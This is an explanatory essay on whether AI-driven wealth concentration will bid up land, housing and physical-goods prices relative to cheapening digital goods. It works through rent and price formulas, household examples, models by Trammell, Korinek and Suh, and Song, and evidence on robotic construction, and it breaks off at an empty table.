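# Will AI-driven wealth concentration raise the prices of land, housing and physical goods?

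## The question and the economic terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes computer work such as software, translation, design and bookkeeping cheaper. It also enriches the people who own AI companies or hold well-paid jobs in them. The supply of land, well-located homes, electricity and many materials does not grow as quickly as the supply of computer work. Economists and commentators disagree about whether people with no stake in AI will therefore pay more for physical necessities, especially housing.

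Suppose a nurse takes home $5,000 a month and spends $2,000 on rent, $200 on software and other digital services, and $2,800 on food, transport and everything else. Over a year, digital prices halve, which saves the nurse $100 a month. Meanwhile, much better-paid employees of AI companies start bidding for the same flats, and the rent rises by 10%, or $200. The same purchases now cost $5,100 a month, but the nurse still takes home $5,000. This kind of bidding is already happening in San Francisco, where house prices have jumped. NPR's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) describes a couple who applied for flats and kept learning that someone ahead of them had offered a higher rent.

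### Inflation, relative prices and purchasing power

The nurse is poorer, but not because of inflation, which is a rise in the general level of prices. Suppose that every household divides its spending as the nurse does, and that the nurse's city houses 1% of them. Halving digital prices lowers the national price index by 2%, and a 10% rent rise in that one city raises it by 0.04%. Average prices therefore fall by almost 2% in the same year that the nurse's pay buys about 2% less.

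The change was in a relative price, which is the price of one good measured against other goods or against incomes. The rent rose by a tenth while digital prices halved, so a month's rent now buys 2.2 times as much software as it did a year ago. A shift that large need not hurt anyone. If the nurse's pay had also risen by 10%, to $5,500, it would have covered the $5,100 with $400 to spare, even with the same rent increase.

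Purchasing power is how much a group's income can buy of the things that group needs. It depends on pay as well as prices, so a pay cut can reduce it even if prices stay the same. If rent rises equally for everyone in a building, the nurse's purchasing power can fall while that of an AI engineer next door rises because of a large pay increase.

Inflation and a rise in the price of one good relative to others need different remedies. A central bank can slow inflation by raising interest rates, which restrains spending across the economy. It cannot add flats near a hospital, and higher rates may well discourage builders from doing so. A central bank can meet a 2% inflation target while rents rise 6% a year and software gets cheaper.

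### Land and the building on it

A home's price covers the structure and the land it stands on. Valuers often estimate the land's value by subtracting the cost of rebuilding the structure from the sale price. If a city flat sells for $900,000 and would cost $350,000 to build today, the remaining $550,000 is the value of the location. Where planning rules are strict, that remainder also includes the value of the legal right to build there. Land rent is what people pay each year to use a location, apart from the building on it.

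Suppose robots halve construction costs. In a town surrounded by open fields, the same flat might have sold for $400,000 before, including $50,000 for the land. Competition among builders would then lower the price to around $225,000. In the crowded city, if nobody can add flats, the same buyers still compete for the same number of homes and can still pay $900,000. The price stays the same, but the structure's share falls to $175,000 and the land's share rises to $725,000, so the site's owner gets the whole saving.

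How much of an ordinary home's value comes from its site is debatable. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality under full automation, the economist Philip Trammell notes that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture. On this view, most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell expects both to matter less in an automated economy. The very rich might outbid one another for the world's finest beach, but they would have no use for the family homes around Kansas City.

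But nearness to other people is a feature of the site, not the building, so what people pay for it is land rent. The Montana comparison shows that acreage is plentiful. Whether good locations are also plentiful depends on how much people will still pay to live close to hospitals, schools, employers and each other once machines do most of the work. Trammell may be right that they will pay less, but Montana's pasture prices are weak evidence for a forecast about human habits.

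### Rent and purchase price

A tenant pays rent. A buyer pays a purchase price, which is roughly today's value of all the rents to come. Call next year's rent R, after upkeep. Let rent grow at a yearly rate g, and let r be the yearly return the buyer could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Adding up the discounted rents gives

P = R/(1 + r) + R(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … = R/(r − g)

as long as r is larger than g and both stay constant. There is a quick way to check it. The buyer earns R/P in rent plus g in rising value, and if the two together fall short of r, the money goes somewhere else and the price drops.

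With a rent of 10, an interest rate of 5% and expected rent growth of 1%, the price is 10/0.04 = 250. If expected growth rises to 2%, the price becomes 10/0.03, or about 333, which is a third higher although the current rent is unchanged. If the interest rate also rises, to 6%, the price is 250 again.

Interest rates and growth could well rise together. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies building data centres compete for the available savings. So faster growth need not raise asset prices, and an AI boom would not necessarily make land a good investment. Similarly, Trammell allows that share prices may fall while dividends rise.

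Renters and home buyers can both be worse off even when house prices stay the same. In the example where the price stays at 250, rent grows at 2% a year instead of 1%, so after ten years it is about 12.2 instead of 11.0. A buyer who borrows the full 250 pays 15 a year in interest at 6%, compared with 12.5 at 5%.

General inflation, by contrast, mostly cancels out of the formula. Two extra points of inflation raise the required return from 5% to 7% and rent growth from 1% to 3%, so the gap is still four points and the price is still 25 times the rent.

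The formula is also sensitive to small changes in r or g when the two are close. At 3% interest and 2% expected growth, the price is 1,000. If expected growth falls to 1.5%, the price falls to 667. Land that everyone expects to become scarcer can therefore lose or gain a third of its price when growth expectations shift, well before rents change.

### Supply elasticity and tradable goods

How far new money pushes up a price depends on how much more of the good people can produce. Supply elasticity measures this as the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 2, a 10% price rise increases the quantity supplied by 20%, and at an elasticity of zero, the quantity does not change.

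Suppose that well-paid newcomers raise the demand for homes in a city by 10% at the old rent. Suppose too that residents cut back by 0.5% for every 1% the rent goes up, by sharing flats or moving away. If the rent rises by p percent and the supply elasticity is e, the new homes have to match the remaining extra demand, so

e × p = 10 − 0.5p, and therefore p = 10/(e + 0.5).

Rents rise by 4% if e is 2, by 10% if e is 0.5, and by 20% if e is zero. In the last case, rents rise until residents have given up just enough space to make room for the newcomers. The same newcomers, with the same demand, raise rents five times as much when e is zero as when e is 2.

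Elasticity also depends on the time period. Hardly any city can add many homes within a year, but over ten years some add a great many and others almost none.

"Physical goods" is too broad a label for this question because the supply of some goods can grow much more easily than that of others. When phones sell well, manufacturers run more shifts and open more production lines. A plot of land in central Paris is a fixed-supply good, one whose quantity hardly grows when its price rises, so extra demand for it goes almost entirely into the price. Many goods fall in between. Paris could hold more flats on the same plots if the city allowed taller buildings. High prices do lead to new power stations and copper mines, but these take years to open.

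The effect of local wealth on a good's price also depends on whether the good is tradable. Phones are tradable because the same factories can supply San Francisco and Lagos, so a few thousand new millionaires in one city barely affect the price. A non-tradable good, such as housing or a haircut, has to be produced where people use it, so local wealth directly affects its price.

A good can be non-tradable without being fixed in supply, and the reverse is also true. Vermeer's paintings can be sold anywhere, although no more can be made. Haircuts have to be provided locally, but a city can gain more hairdressers if they can afford to live within reach of the salon, so the price of a haircut partly reflects local land rent. Hairdressers' pay may also have to keep up with pay in faster-growing trades, which is known as the Baumol effect. Homes in sought-after places dominate the debate because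 they are both non-tradable and close to fixed in supply.

### Who holds AI wealth in late 2026

AI wealth means the income and asset gains that go to the owners and highly paid staff of AI companies and their suppliers. Much of this wealth became easier to spend on 19 November 2026, when shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) reported selling shares at $83 each. It sold about $93.5 billion worth in the public offering and another $26.0 billion to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nearly all of that money went to Anthropic, while existing shareholders who sold in the offering received about $2 billion.

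Reports give different total values for Anthropic. Its shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses that price to value the company at $1.3 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), relaying the Financial Times, gives $1.5 trillion at the lower offer price. The two totals imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. Share options and stock awards that staff have yet to turn into shares probably account for much of the gap.

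Those awards are the part of AI wealth most likely to be spent on homes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied the options and stock units in the company's prospectus by the offer price, which gives an average of $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The average is a poor guide to any one person's wealth. The prospectus does not give the distribution, and staff would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, plus tax. The stock units had not yet vested, so staff must stay longer to receive them. The total also leaves out any shares that founders and staff already own outright. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. They would have to sell the rest or borrow against it before it could pay for a home.

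OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not listed, but its staff have been selling shares for years. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026) that OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in a deal that valued the company at $852 billion. Staff had sold $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Fortunes held in shares can shrink before anyone spends them. According to Faisal's account from early December, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after wanting $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It had secured about $11 billion and put off the listing to the first half of 2027.

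SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026. Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reported that the listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

Some of the gains spread further, through listed companies. Dina reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, so anyone whose pension fund holds shares in those two companies has a small indirect stake in Anthropic. But Trammell notes that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* that the richest 1% of Americans now hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3%. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the top 0.1% have more than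 doubled their wealth since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%. These figures cover wealth from every source and don't isolate the part that came from AI.

### Three positions

Some people expect AI wealth to bid up the prices of things that stay scarce, starting with land and well-located homes, so that those who don't share in the gains lose purchasing power even as digital goods become nearly free. Others expect AI and robots to make building, energy and manufacturing so much cheaper that the prices of housing and physical goods fall for almost everyone. A third view is that the outcome depends on how households spend the money they save on digital goods, because they could use it to bid for existing flats or to buy things that producers can easily make more of.

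## The case that AI wealth will bid up whatever stays scarce

The argument that new wealth will flow into scarce land predates the current AI boom. Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, made it in 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *The surprising link between technology and the price of land*. He argued that technology was making digital devices cheaper every year and increasing the value of urban land. In many rich countries, most of the growth in wealth over the previous 40 years had been in property, mainly in urban land rather than buildings.

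Software companies create a lot of wealth with few workers. Facebook employed about 6,000 people when it was worth $170 billion. Most of the gains go to people who are already well off, and they can use only so many phones and tablets, so they spend a growing share of their income on fashion, design, brands and homes in particular places. If the land under those homes is limited, its price rises. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* applies the same reasoning to AI, which may make digital services much cheaper but cannot add land in Tokyo or Manhattan.

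Turner's claim is directly about relative prices, but it is only partly supported by the history behind it. Turner also attributed past price rises to investors who expected further gains and to 25 years of falling interest rates. Lower interest rates raise the price of land but not the rent tenants pay. Turner suspected that software had helped to lower interest rates, because a company like Facebook hardly needed to borrow. This last argument does not apply to AI companies, which need huge sums for data centres and may push interest rates up.

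*Designing the Dual Currency*, an unsigned design note, makes the argument more bluntly. It develops a proposal by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, for separate currencies for physical and digital goods. In the note, a software engineer's digital income "bids up atom-economy housing", meaning housing as a physical good, and a teacher cannot compete. But the engineer outbids the teacher by earning more, and it makes no difference whether the money came from digital work. A surgeon on the same salary would have the same effect on rents.

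Mostaque's own published remarks are mostly about income and ownership, and none of those cited here forecasts house prices. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, Mostaque complained that old people own the properties and extract rent from the young, and asked how workers will obtain capital once capital no longer needs them. In The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), Mostaque worried that economic activity will pass to AIs, which need computing power but no housing or food, while people still need shelter. Intelligent Internet's *The Last Economy*, which announces Mostaque's book, is about the failings of GDP and people shut out of the gains.

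### One hundred households

In a simple example, 100 households each earn 100 and spend 30% of it on housing. There are 100 units of housing, so each household rents one for 30. Then ten households start earning 1,000 each, while the other ninety still earn 100.

If everyone still spends 30% of their income on housing, total housing spending rises from 3,000 to 5,700 and the rent becomes 57 per unit. Each of the ninety still spends 30, which now rents 0.53 of a unit. If the ten spend only 10% of their extra income on housing, total housing spending is 3,900, the rent is 39, and each of the ninety gets 0.77 of a unit.

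| What happens | Rent per unit | Space for each of the ninety | Housing bill for each of the ninety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| Ten households earn 1,000 and spend 30% on housing | 57 | 0.53 | 30 |
| The ten spend only 10% of their extra income on housing | 39 | 0.77 | 30 |
| The ten spend 30%, and the supply elasticity is 1 instead of zero | 41 | 0.73 | 30 |
| The ten spend 30%, and the ninety earn 20% more | 62 | 0.58 | 36 |
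| The ten spend 30%, and the ninety give up space reluctantly | 72 | 0.65 | 46 |
| The ten spend 30%, and the ninety earn half as much | 44 | 0.34 | 15 |

The ninety lose nearly half their space if the housing supply is fixed, but about a quarter if builders add 1% more housing for every 1% rise in rent.

The spending shares matter about as much. If everyone spends the same share of income on housing and the stock is fixed, each household's share of the housing equals its share of total income. The ten earn 10,000 out of 19,000, or 53%, so they occupy 53% of the housing. That is more than five units each, which is plausible if a unit is a certain amount of floor space in a good location, but much less so if it is an ordinary family home. This is why Trammell doubts that the very rich will bid for houses around Kansas City. Turner would reply that location takes a growing share of spending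 as people get richer.

It is also convenient to assume that the ninety always spend 30% on housing. They can't rent 0.53 of a flat, so people share or move further out, and many pay more to avoid doing either. The "reluctant" row assumes that if rent quadrupled, the ninety would give up only half their space. They keep more room than in the basic case, but housing takes 46 of their 100, which leaves 54 for everything else instead of 70.

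The ninety also gain nothing from AI in the basic case. Giving them a 20% raise would restore only about a tenth of the space they lost, because they would spend part of the raise bidding against each other and the ten. If everyone's pay doubled, including the ten's, rents would double too and nobody would have more room. The ninety could still buy more of everything else, and with cheap digital goods that could be worth a lot to them.

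The example also leaves open who owns the units. The ten pay the entire 2,700 increase in total rent, and the owners of the 100 units collect it. If the ninety own their homes, they can stay or let a room at the new rent. Trammell notes that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but also that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The example fits tenants and first-time buyers best.

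Tomas Pueyo accepts this mechanism but is not worried by it. In *AI*, Pueyo imagines machines producing nearly everything and a government printing money to pay everyone an income. Only the prices of truly scarce things would rise much, which Pueyo considers desirable because scarce things should have high prices. That is harder to accept if the scarce things include a flat within reach of a hospital, a school or a job, and not just paintings and beachfront villas.

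### When capital replaces labour

The outlook is worse if the ninety lose income. Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains how that could happen. So far, machines and workers have mostly needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. In developed countries this has kept capital's share of national income between 20% and 40%. If robots can use the hammers, extra capital keeps earning a return without extra workers, and capital's share rises towards 100%.

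Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth is now. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell puts the US Gini at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

This is an argument about inequality, and by itself it does not imply higher rents. In the last row of the table, the ninety earn 50 each instead of 100. The rent is 44, compared with 57 in the basic case, because the ninety have less to bid with. Yet each of them gets only 0.34 of a unit. Rents could fall while the housing problem worsens, so anyone who tests this position by rents alone could miss the case its supporters fear most.

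Trammell has since become less sure of the premise that labour will be fully automated. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell's later essay for Forethought, suggests that people may keep wanting some things that only human labour can provide. If they do, wages could remain a large share of income, and the ninety would have money to bid with.

### Land and energy as the last limits

AI companies may also bid against rich households for scarce resources, because they need sites, power and minerals for their machines. Some economists expect these to stay scarce the longest. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek consider whether AI could speed up growth until production runs into limits such as land or energy, which have not recently held growth back much.

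The pseudonymous forum writer parrotrobot argues in *parrotrobot's shortform* that automation lowers wages only if people have to compete with machines for things people cannot produce, such as land or energy. Otherwise, workers who lost out could leave the automated economy and build an economy like that of 2025 elsewhere, so their wages could not fall below what they earned before. But leaving takes land and energy, and would be expensive if machines had bid up the price of both.

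*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this formally, treating work as a collection of tasks that machines take over in order of difficulty. None of its four main scenarios includes a fixed factor, an input whose quantity cannot grow. In the mildest scenario, automation continues at its traditional pace, some tasks always remain for people, and wages rise forever.

They then add a fixed factor, M, which stands for things like land, minerals and sunlight, and assume its owners receive 10% of all income. In the same mild scenario, wages now peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarce compared with capital, and a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work earns. Wages had been rising because investors kept adding machines, which made the remaining human tasks more valuable. With M fixed, each new machine has less land and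 energy to work with, so investment earns a lower return and slows down, and automation outpaces it.

Korinek and Suh write about output and wages. Their model has a single consumer good and no housing, but it does include a price for M. Call the wage w and the yearly payment for a unit of the fixed factor Q. Let K be the stock of capital and L the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either can do the same work. Once labour has stopped being scarce, dividing their equation for the wage by their equation for Q gives

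w/Q = 9 × M/(K + L)

when the fixed factor receives 10% of income. This ratio is the amount of land a wage can rent. If K + L doubles, the ratio halves. The wage itself, measured in ordinary goods, falls by only about 7%, while the payment for land rises by about 87%. A worker in this economy could afford nearly as many manufactured goods as before and half as much land. Better technology does not change the ratio directly, since it raises w and Q by the same percentage. People could then buy more goods and still have no more room.

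Korinek and Suh also examine AI that speeds up research, which can make wages grow explosively. They do not combine this with the fixed factor, although they think both forces are likely to matter. The 10% share is also an assumption, and it stays the same however scarce M becomes. In reality, it could shrink if machines can operate without land, or grow if they cannot.

Companies' bids can also raise rents in the example of the 100 households. Suppose no household gets richer, but an AI company finds that machines on one unit of land earn 60 a year after all other costs. It will keep renting units until the rent reaches 60. The households still spend 3,000 in total, which now rents only 50 units, and the company takes the other 50. The limit that Trammell sees on rich people's appetite for ordinary homes does not apply to the company, because it will rent another site whenever the site earns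 more than it costs.

But companies do not need sites next to hospitals and schools. Trammell expects that robot factories could be built in the emptiest parts of the world, and notes that American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil. Companies' bidding should therefore raise the price of power and remote land long before it raises the price of city flats, and data-centre demand for electricity is the part of that bidding to watch now.

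History also suggests that a factor in fixed supply can lose its importance if people find a substitute for it. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land much scarcer and raised land rents sharply. Rents instead stayed close to flat, which the essay attributes to steam engines letting coal replace fuel that had previously come from the land.

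Land in cities did not necessarily follow the same course. Coal could replace fields as a source of fuel, but people still needed land near London to live there. Turner points out that two of Britain's five richest families in 2014 were those of a duke and an earl whose ancestors had owned the fields that London expanded across in the nineteenth century.

The same distinction limits the best-known figure on the optimistic side. Trammell puts the share of world income paid for natural resources at about 5%, far below its level in the distant past and with few signs of recovery. If land and minerals were becoming the main limit on the economy, that share should be rising. However, the 5% leaves out urban land, and Trammell notes in a footnote that including it would make the share much higher. The figure is good evidence that farmland, oil and ores are not yet the main limits, but it is little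 evidence about rents in expensive cities. Trammell expects the natural-resource share to reach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, and thinks it may stay low for a long time before that.

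## The case that AI will make housing and goods cheaper

People who expect AI to make housing and goods cheaper start with the cost of labour. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that AI would lower prices because people work at almost every stage of production. The price of a brick covers the pay of whoever dug the clay, ran the kiln and drove the lorry. If machines do those jobs, and other machines build the machines, the price falls towards the cost of clay and energy.

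Altman applied this to a house. Robots would use solar power to build it from materials they mined and refined on the site, so it would cost little more than renting the robots. He then imagined the prices of housing, food and education halving every two years for decades. At that rate, the price of a $320,000 house would fall to $10,000 in ten years.

Five years later, part of Altman's forecast has come true. Software now reads legal documents and gives medical advice, as he predicted. The price of AI has fallen much faster than he imagined house prices would. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he wrote that the price of a given amount of AI text fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024.

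House prices have barely moved compared with the halving every two years that Altman described. The median US asking price was $415,000 in October 2026, only 2.3% lower than a year earlier, according to *Faster Permits and Robot Factories Help* (Kaufman 2026). If prices had fallen at Altman's rate since 2021, houses would now cost about a seventh of what they did then. But Altman gave no starting date for the halving, and he did not expect robots to do assembly-line work until about 2031.

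### How building could become cheap

Austin Vernon's 2023 blog post *Rapid Construction Techniques* argued that humanoid robots could build an ordinary house in a day using traditional methods. If a house takes one day instead of 200, a city can build houses at the same rate with a two-hundredth as many sites under construction at any time. It could then assign an inspector to every crew, or have a small team watch video from the robots, and the robots could fix faults on the spot.

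Faster approvals might save more time than faster building. In Branson (2026), *Can robots solve the housing crisis?*, the surveyor Séamus Carroll says that automation on site might save weeks, while AI in planning and building control could save years. A builder who pays 10% interest on a $200,000 lot spends $20,000 for each year of delay, which is 5% of the price of a $400,000 home. According to a builders' association study cited by Kaufman, regulatory costs make up 26.4% of the price of a new home, but much of that is fees and building-code requirements, which faster approvals would not reduce.

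Cheap energy and transport would also give people more places to live. If passengers can work or sleep in a self-driving car, some will accept an hour's ride instead of half an hour. Doubling the distance they can travel quadruples the land they can choose from. Pueyo also imagines machines making deserts habitable and building cities at the poles. In Pueyo's illustration of that world, a five-bedroom house in the suburbs of Paris costs $100,000.

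### Fewer reasons to live in expensive cities

Many people accept high rents in a city because jobs there pay more. Suppose an office job pays $30,000 a year more after tax in London than in a small town. Someone who likes both places equally will pay up to $30,000 a year extra to live in London, and competition among such people pushes the rent gap towards that figure. If AI takes over much of the office work and the pay gap shrinks to $10,000, the rent gap should shrink as well. Remote work has a similar effect, because people can leave London and keep their salary. People who live on a pension or a government payment could move wherever homes are cheap and easy to build.

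This could help people like the nurse in the earlier example, whose job stays in the city while some of the office workers bidding for the same flats leave. It helps the office workers much less, since they could end up with less space even at lower rents, like the ninety households that lost half their pay.

It is also unclear how many high earners would move away. AI companies are currently adding rich buyers in San Francisco, and a small group of them can keep rents high in a city with few homes even after many other people leave. Land may not stay cheap in the places people move to, either. Kaufman says land values have outpaced wages in southern cities such as Nashville, Durham and Charleston.

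### Higher interest rates and lower house prices

An AI boom could also make homes cheaper to buy by raising interest rates. How far rates might rise depends on how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another, which economists measure with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. At an elasticity of 1, an extra point of economic growth raises interest rates by one point. In Macro Musings' *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin takes 1 as a benchmark but thinks the best estimates are lower, at about 0.7. At that elasticity, rates would rise by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 points.

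The earlier home, with a yearly rent of 10, an interest rate of 5% and rent growth of 1%, sold for 250. If economic growth speeds up by two points and rents keep pace, rent growth rises to 3% and the interest rate to about 7.9%. The price is then 10/(0.079 − 0.03), or roughly 206, which is almost a fifth lower.

The lower price again does not help tenants or borrowers, whose yearly interest on the whole price rises from 12.5 to about 16. It helps buyers with cash, and people who hold AI wealth are more likely to have cash than first-time buyers are.

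Interest rates have risen, but by much less than a very fast boom would imply. In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year interest rate after inflation at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. Kaufman reports that 30-year mortgage rates reached a three-year high of 7.40% in October, and that monthly payments are now too high for first-time buyers even as asking prices soften.

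### Falling prices in a growing economy

Some economists would like AI to cause deflation, a fall in the general level of prices. Deflation has a bad reputation because it often follows a collapse in spending, when shops cut prices because customers have stopped buying, incomes fall and debts become harder to repay. In *Less Than Zero* (1997), the economist George Selgin argued that prices can also fall for a good reason, when firms produce more with the same resources. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* recounts Selgin's main historical example, the period from 1873 to 1896, when prices fell by nearly 30% while output and real wages rose.

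Selgin proposed that central banks keep total spending on a steady path and let prices fall as productivity rises. The economist David Beckworth applied this idea to AI in September 2025. In his example, which Jang describes, AI raises output by 6% a year and the central bank keeps total income growing at 4%. Prices then fall by about 2% a year, while incomes still rise in dollars.

A central bank that targets 2% inflation would have to prevent that fall by holding interest rates lower and letting the supply of money and credit grow faster, until total income rose by about 8% a year. Selgin objects that the new money arrives as cheap loans, which encourage companies to start projects that will fail once interest rates go back up.

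In the long run, relative prices are the same whether the central bank lets the average price fall or keeps it steady. Halperin illustrates this with a town of 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive and halves its costs. If the other 99 firms leave their prices alone, the productive firm halves its price and the average falls by 0.5%. If the central bank keeps the average steady, the 99 raise their prices by about 0.5% and the productive firm cuts its price by slightly less than half. Either way, its product costs half as much as the others. Halperin prefers the first outcome because only one firm has to change its price.

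The same holds for rent. Suppose that households spend 30% of their income on housing and that nobody can add any homes. With Beckworth's 6% growth in output, the yearly changes are:

| | Income growth held at 4% | Inflation held at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | +4.0% | +8.0% |
| Rent | +4.0% | +8.0% |
| Prices of everything else | −4.6% | −0.6% |
| General price level | −2.0% | +2.0% |

In both columns, rent rises about 8.6 points faster than other prices and takes the same share of the average income. The choice of policy does matter to people with incomes or debts fixed in dollars. A pensioner on a fixed payment can buy more each year in the first column and less in the second, although rent goes up in both. Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages do better in the second, because their incomes rise faster while their payments stay the same.

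Kevin Warsh, chair of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has said that AI will make "almost everything cost less", according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. But he also calls 2% inflation "a firm fixed target", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. If the Fed meets that target, overall prices will keep rising, and American households will gain from AI mainly if their pay rises faster than prices.

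In a survey of 45 academic economists reported by GlobeSt (2026), 58% expected the AI boom to change inflation by 0.2% or less. Jang adds that a company without competitors can keep the savings from AI instead of cutting its prices, and that low prices don't help people who have lost their income.

### What robots have done to building costs so far

Construction productivity has grown slowly. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, cites estimates that it rose only about 10% between 1947 and 2010. Robots have also disappointed before. Branson recalls that in 2020 a Yorkshire company said its bricklaying robot could build a house in two weeks, and that Britain's housing shortage has since got worse.

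The clearest recent gains are in speed. Two Californian companies finished Sacramento's first permitted concrete-printed home in 12 days (Quirke, 2026, *Concrete home printed in 12 days could set permitting precedent*). Robots are also helping to build 106 homes in Salida, Colorado (Quirke, 2026, *Robots build one of world's largest printed neighbourhoods*). But the founder of Terran Robotics, which makes a competing system, told Green Builder Media that concrete printing is too expensive and produces houses people don't want (*Tech Brings Us Closer to Lower Cost, Higher Performance Homes*).

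Other companies make parts of houses in factories. Reframe Systems, founded by former Amazon Robotics executives, uses robotic arms to build panels and modules that crews assemble on site. Quirke (2026), in *Former Amazon Robotics executives take on house-building*, reports that the company has raised $40 million and will open a second factory in Massachusetts.

The best evidence on prices comes from D.R. Horton, an American homebuilder that built about 85,000 homes last year. Kaufman reports that it has agreed to produce more than 1,250 homes over several years with Promise Robotics, whose robots make components such as stairs, doors and window frames. That is about 1.5% of one year's output. Promise says the homes will sell at current market rates, so the builder would keep any savings at first. Buyers may still benefit later if higher profits lead builders to start more homes.

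The Minneapolis Fed points out that the AI boom is making some building work more expensive, because data centres need many of the same inputs. The savings from robots would have to exceed that increase before buyers paid less.

### The price of the site

Altman's cheap house is built "on land you already own", but most tenants own no land. When a city cannot add homes, builders compete for lots, so the saving from cheaper construction goes to landowners, as with the earlier $900,000 flat. If robots cut the cost of building a house by $50,000, every builder can offer $50,000 more for the next lot, and a builder who offers less will lose it.

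A new programme gives 30 American cities $450,000 to $750,000 each to speed up permits. Kaufman, a developer, argues that this programme and the robot deal can both shorten the work, but neither makes the lot cheaper or changes how many homes the owner may build on it. Kaufman sells advice on land deals, which may influence this view, but the reasoning holds wherever zoning limits the number of homes. Where builders can add floors or spread outwards, cheaper construction should lead to more homes and lower rents.

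Even the optimists expect some land to become more expensive. In *Three Observations*, Altman predicted that the prices of many goods would fall dramatically but the price of land "may rise even more dramatically". Pueyo imagines a world where a house near Paris costs $100,000 and a flat in the middle of Manhattan costs $100 million. Halperin also thinks that scarce land could make housing more expensive, but does not know whether that would outweigh the other effects.

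*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) examines how cheaper goods could raise land prices. If people spend less in total on the goods that machines make, they have more money left to bid for land.

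## The case that it depends on where the saved money is spent

Song Zichen of the City University of Hong Kong expressed that condition as an equation in the September 2026 paper *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*. If the price of software halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on software and have less left to bid for land. On this view, cheaper digital goods raise land rents only if people spend less on them in total.

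### Song's model

Households in the model buy x units of an automated good (such as software), s units of a good in fixed supply (such as living space in a city), and z units of a mixture of everything else. The mixture costs 1 per unit. Firms can turn one unit of it into A units of the automated good, and competition keeps the price of the automated good at 1/A. Better AI raises A. If A rises from 1 to 10, the price of the automated good falls from 1 to 0.1.

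Each household tries to make v(x) + β log s + γ log z as large as possible. The function v gives the benefit of the automated good, and the numbers β and γ measure how much the household values space and everything else. Because of the logarithms, a household always divides its spending on space and everything else in the ratio β to γ, whatever the prices. If p is the rent for one unit of space, then

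p × s = (β/γ) × z

Adding up all households gives pS = (β/γ)Z, where the capital letters are totals. The economy starts with M units of everything else. Firms use up X/A of them to make the automated good, which is also what households pay for it. Writing q for the price 1/A, that amount is qX, and households consume the remaining M − qX. So

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Rent does not use up any of M, because landlords spend what tenants pay them. M, S, β and γ stay the same as AI improves, so the rent rises when total spending on the automated good falls, and vice versa.

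### How quickly people tire of the automated good

Whether total spending falls depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. Song measures this with a number, ρ. When a household has 1% more of the good, the value it places on another unit drops by ρ percent. Doubling the quantity cuts that value by about 30% if ρ is 0.5, by half if ρ is 1, and by three quarters if ρ is 2.

If the price falls to a tenth, households keep buying until another unit is worth about a tenth of what it was before. If ρ is 1, they need ten times as much to reach that point, so they spend the same as before. If ρ is 2, they need only between three and four times as much, so they spend much less. If ρ is 0.5, they would want a hundred times as much, which they can't afford, so they give up other things to buy as much as they can.

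To put numbers on this, suppose each household starts with 10 units of everything else and owns one unit of space. Let β and γ both be 1, and let the value of another unit of the automated good be 2x^(−ρ). Households then buy the quantity x that solves

10A = x + x^ρ/2

and the rent is p = 10 − x/A. With ρ = 2 and A = 1, the first equation gives x = 3.58, so the rent is 6.42. With A = 10, it gives x = 13.18, which costs only 1.32, and the rent is 8.68.

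| When A rises from 1 to 10 | Quantity of the automated good | Spending on it | Rent for one unit of space |
|---|---|---|---|
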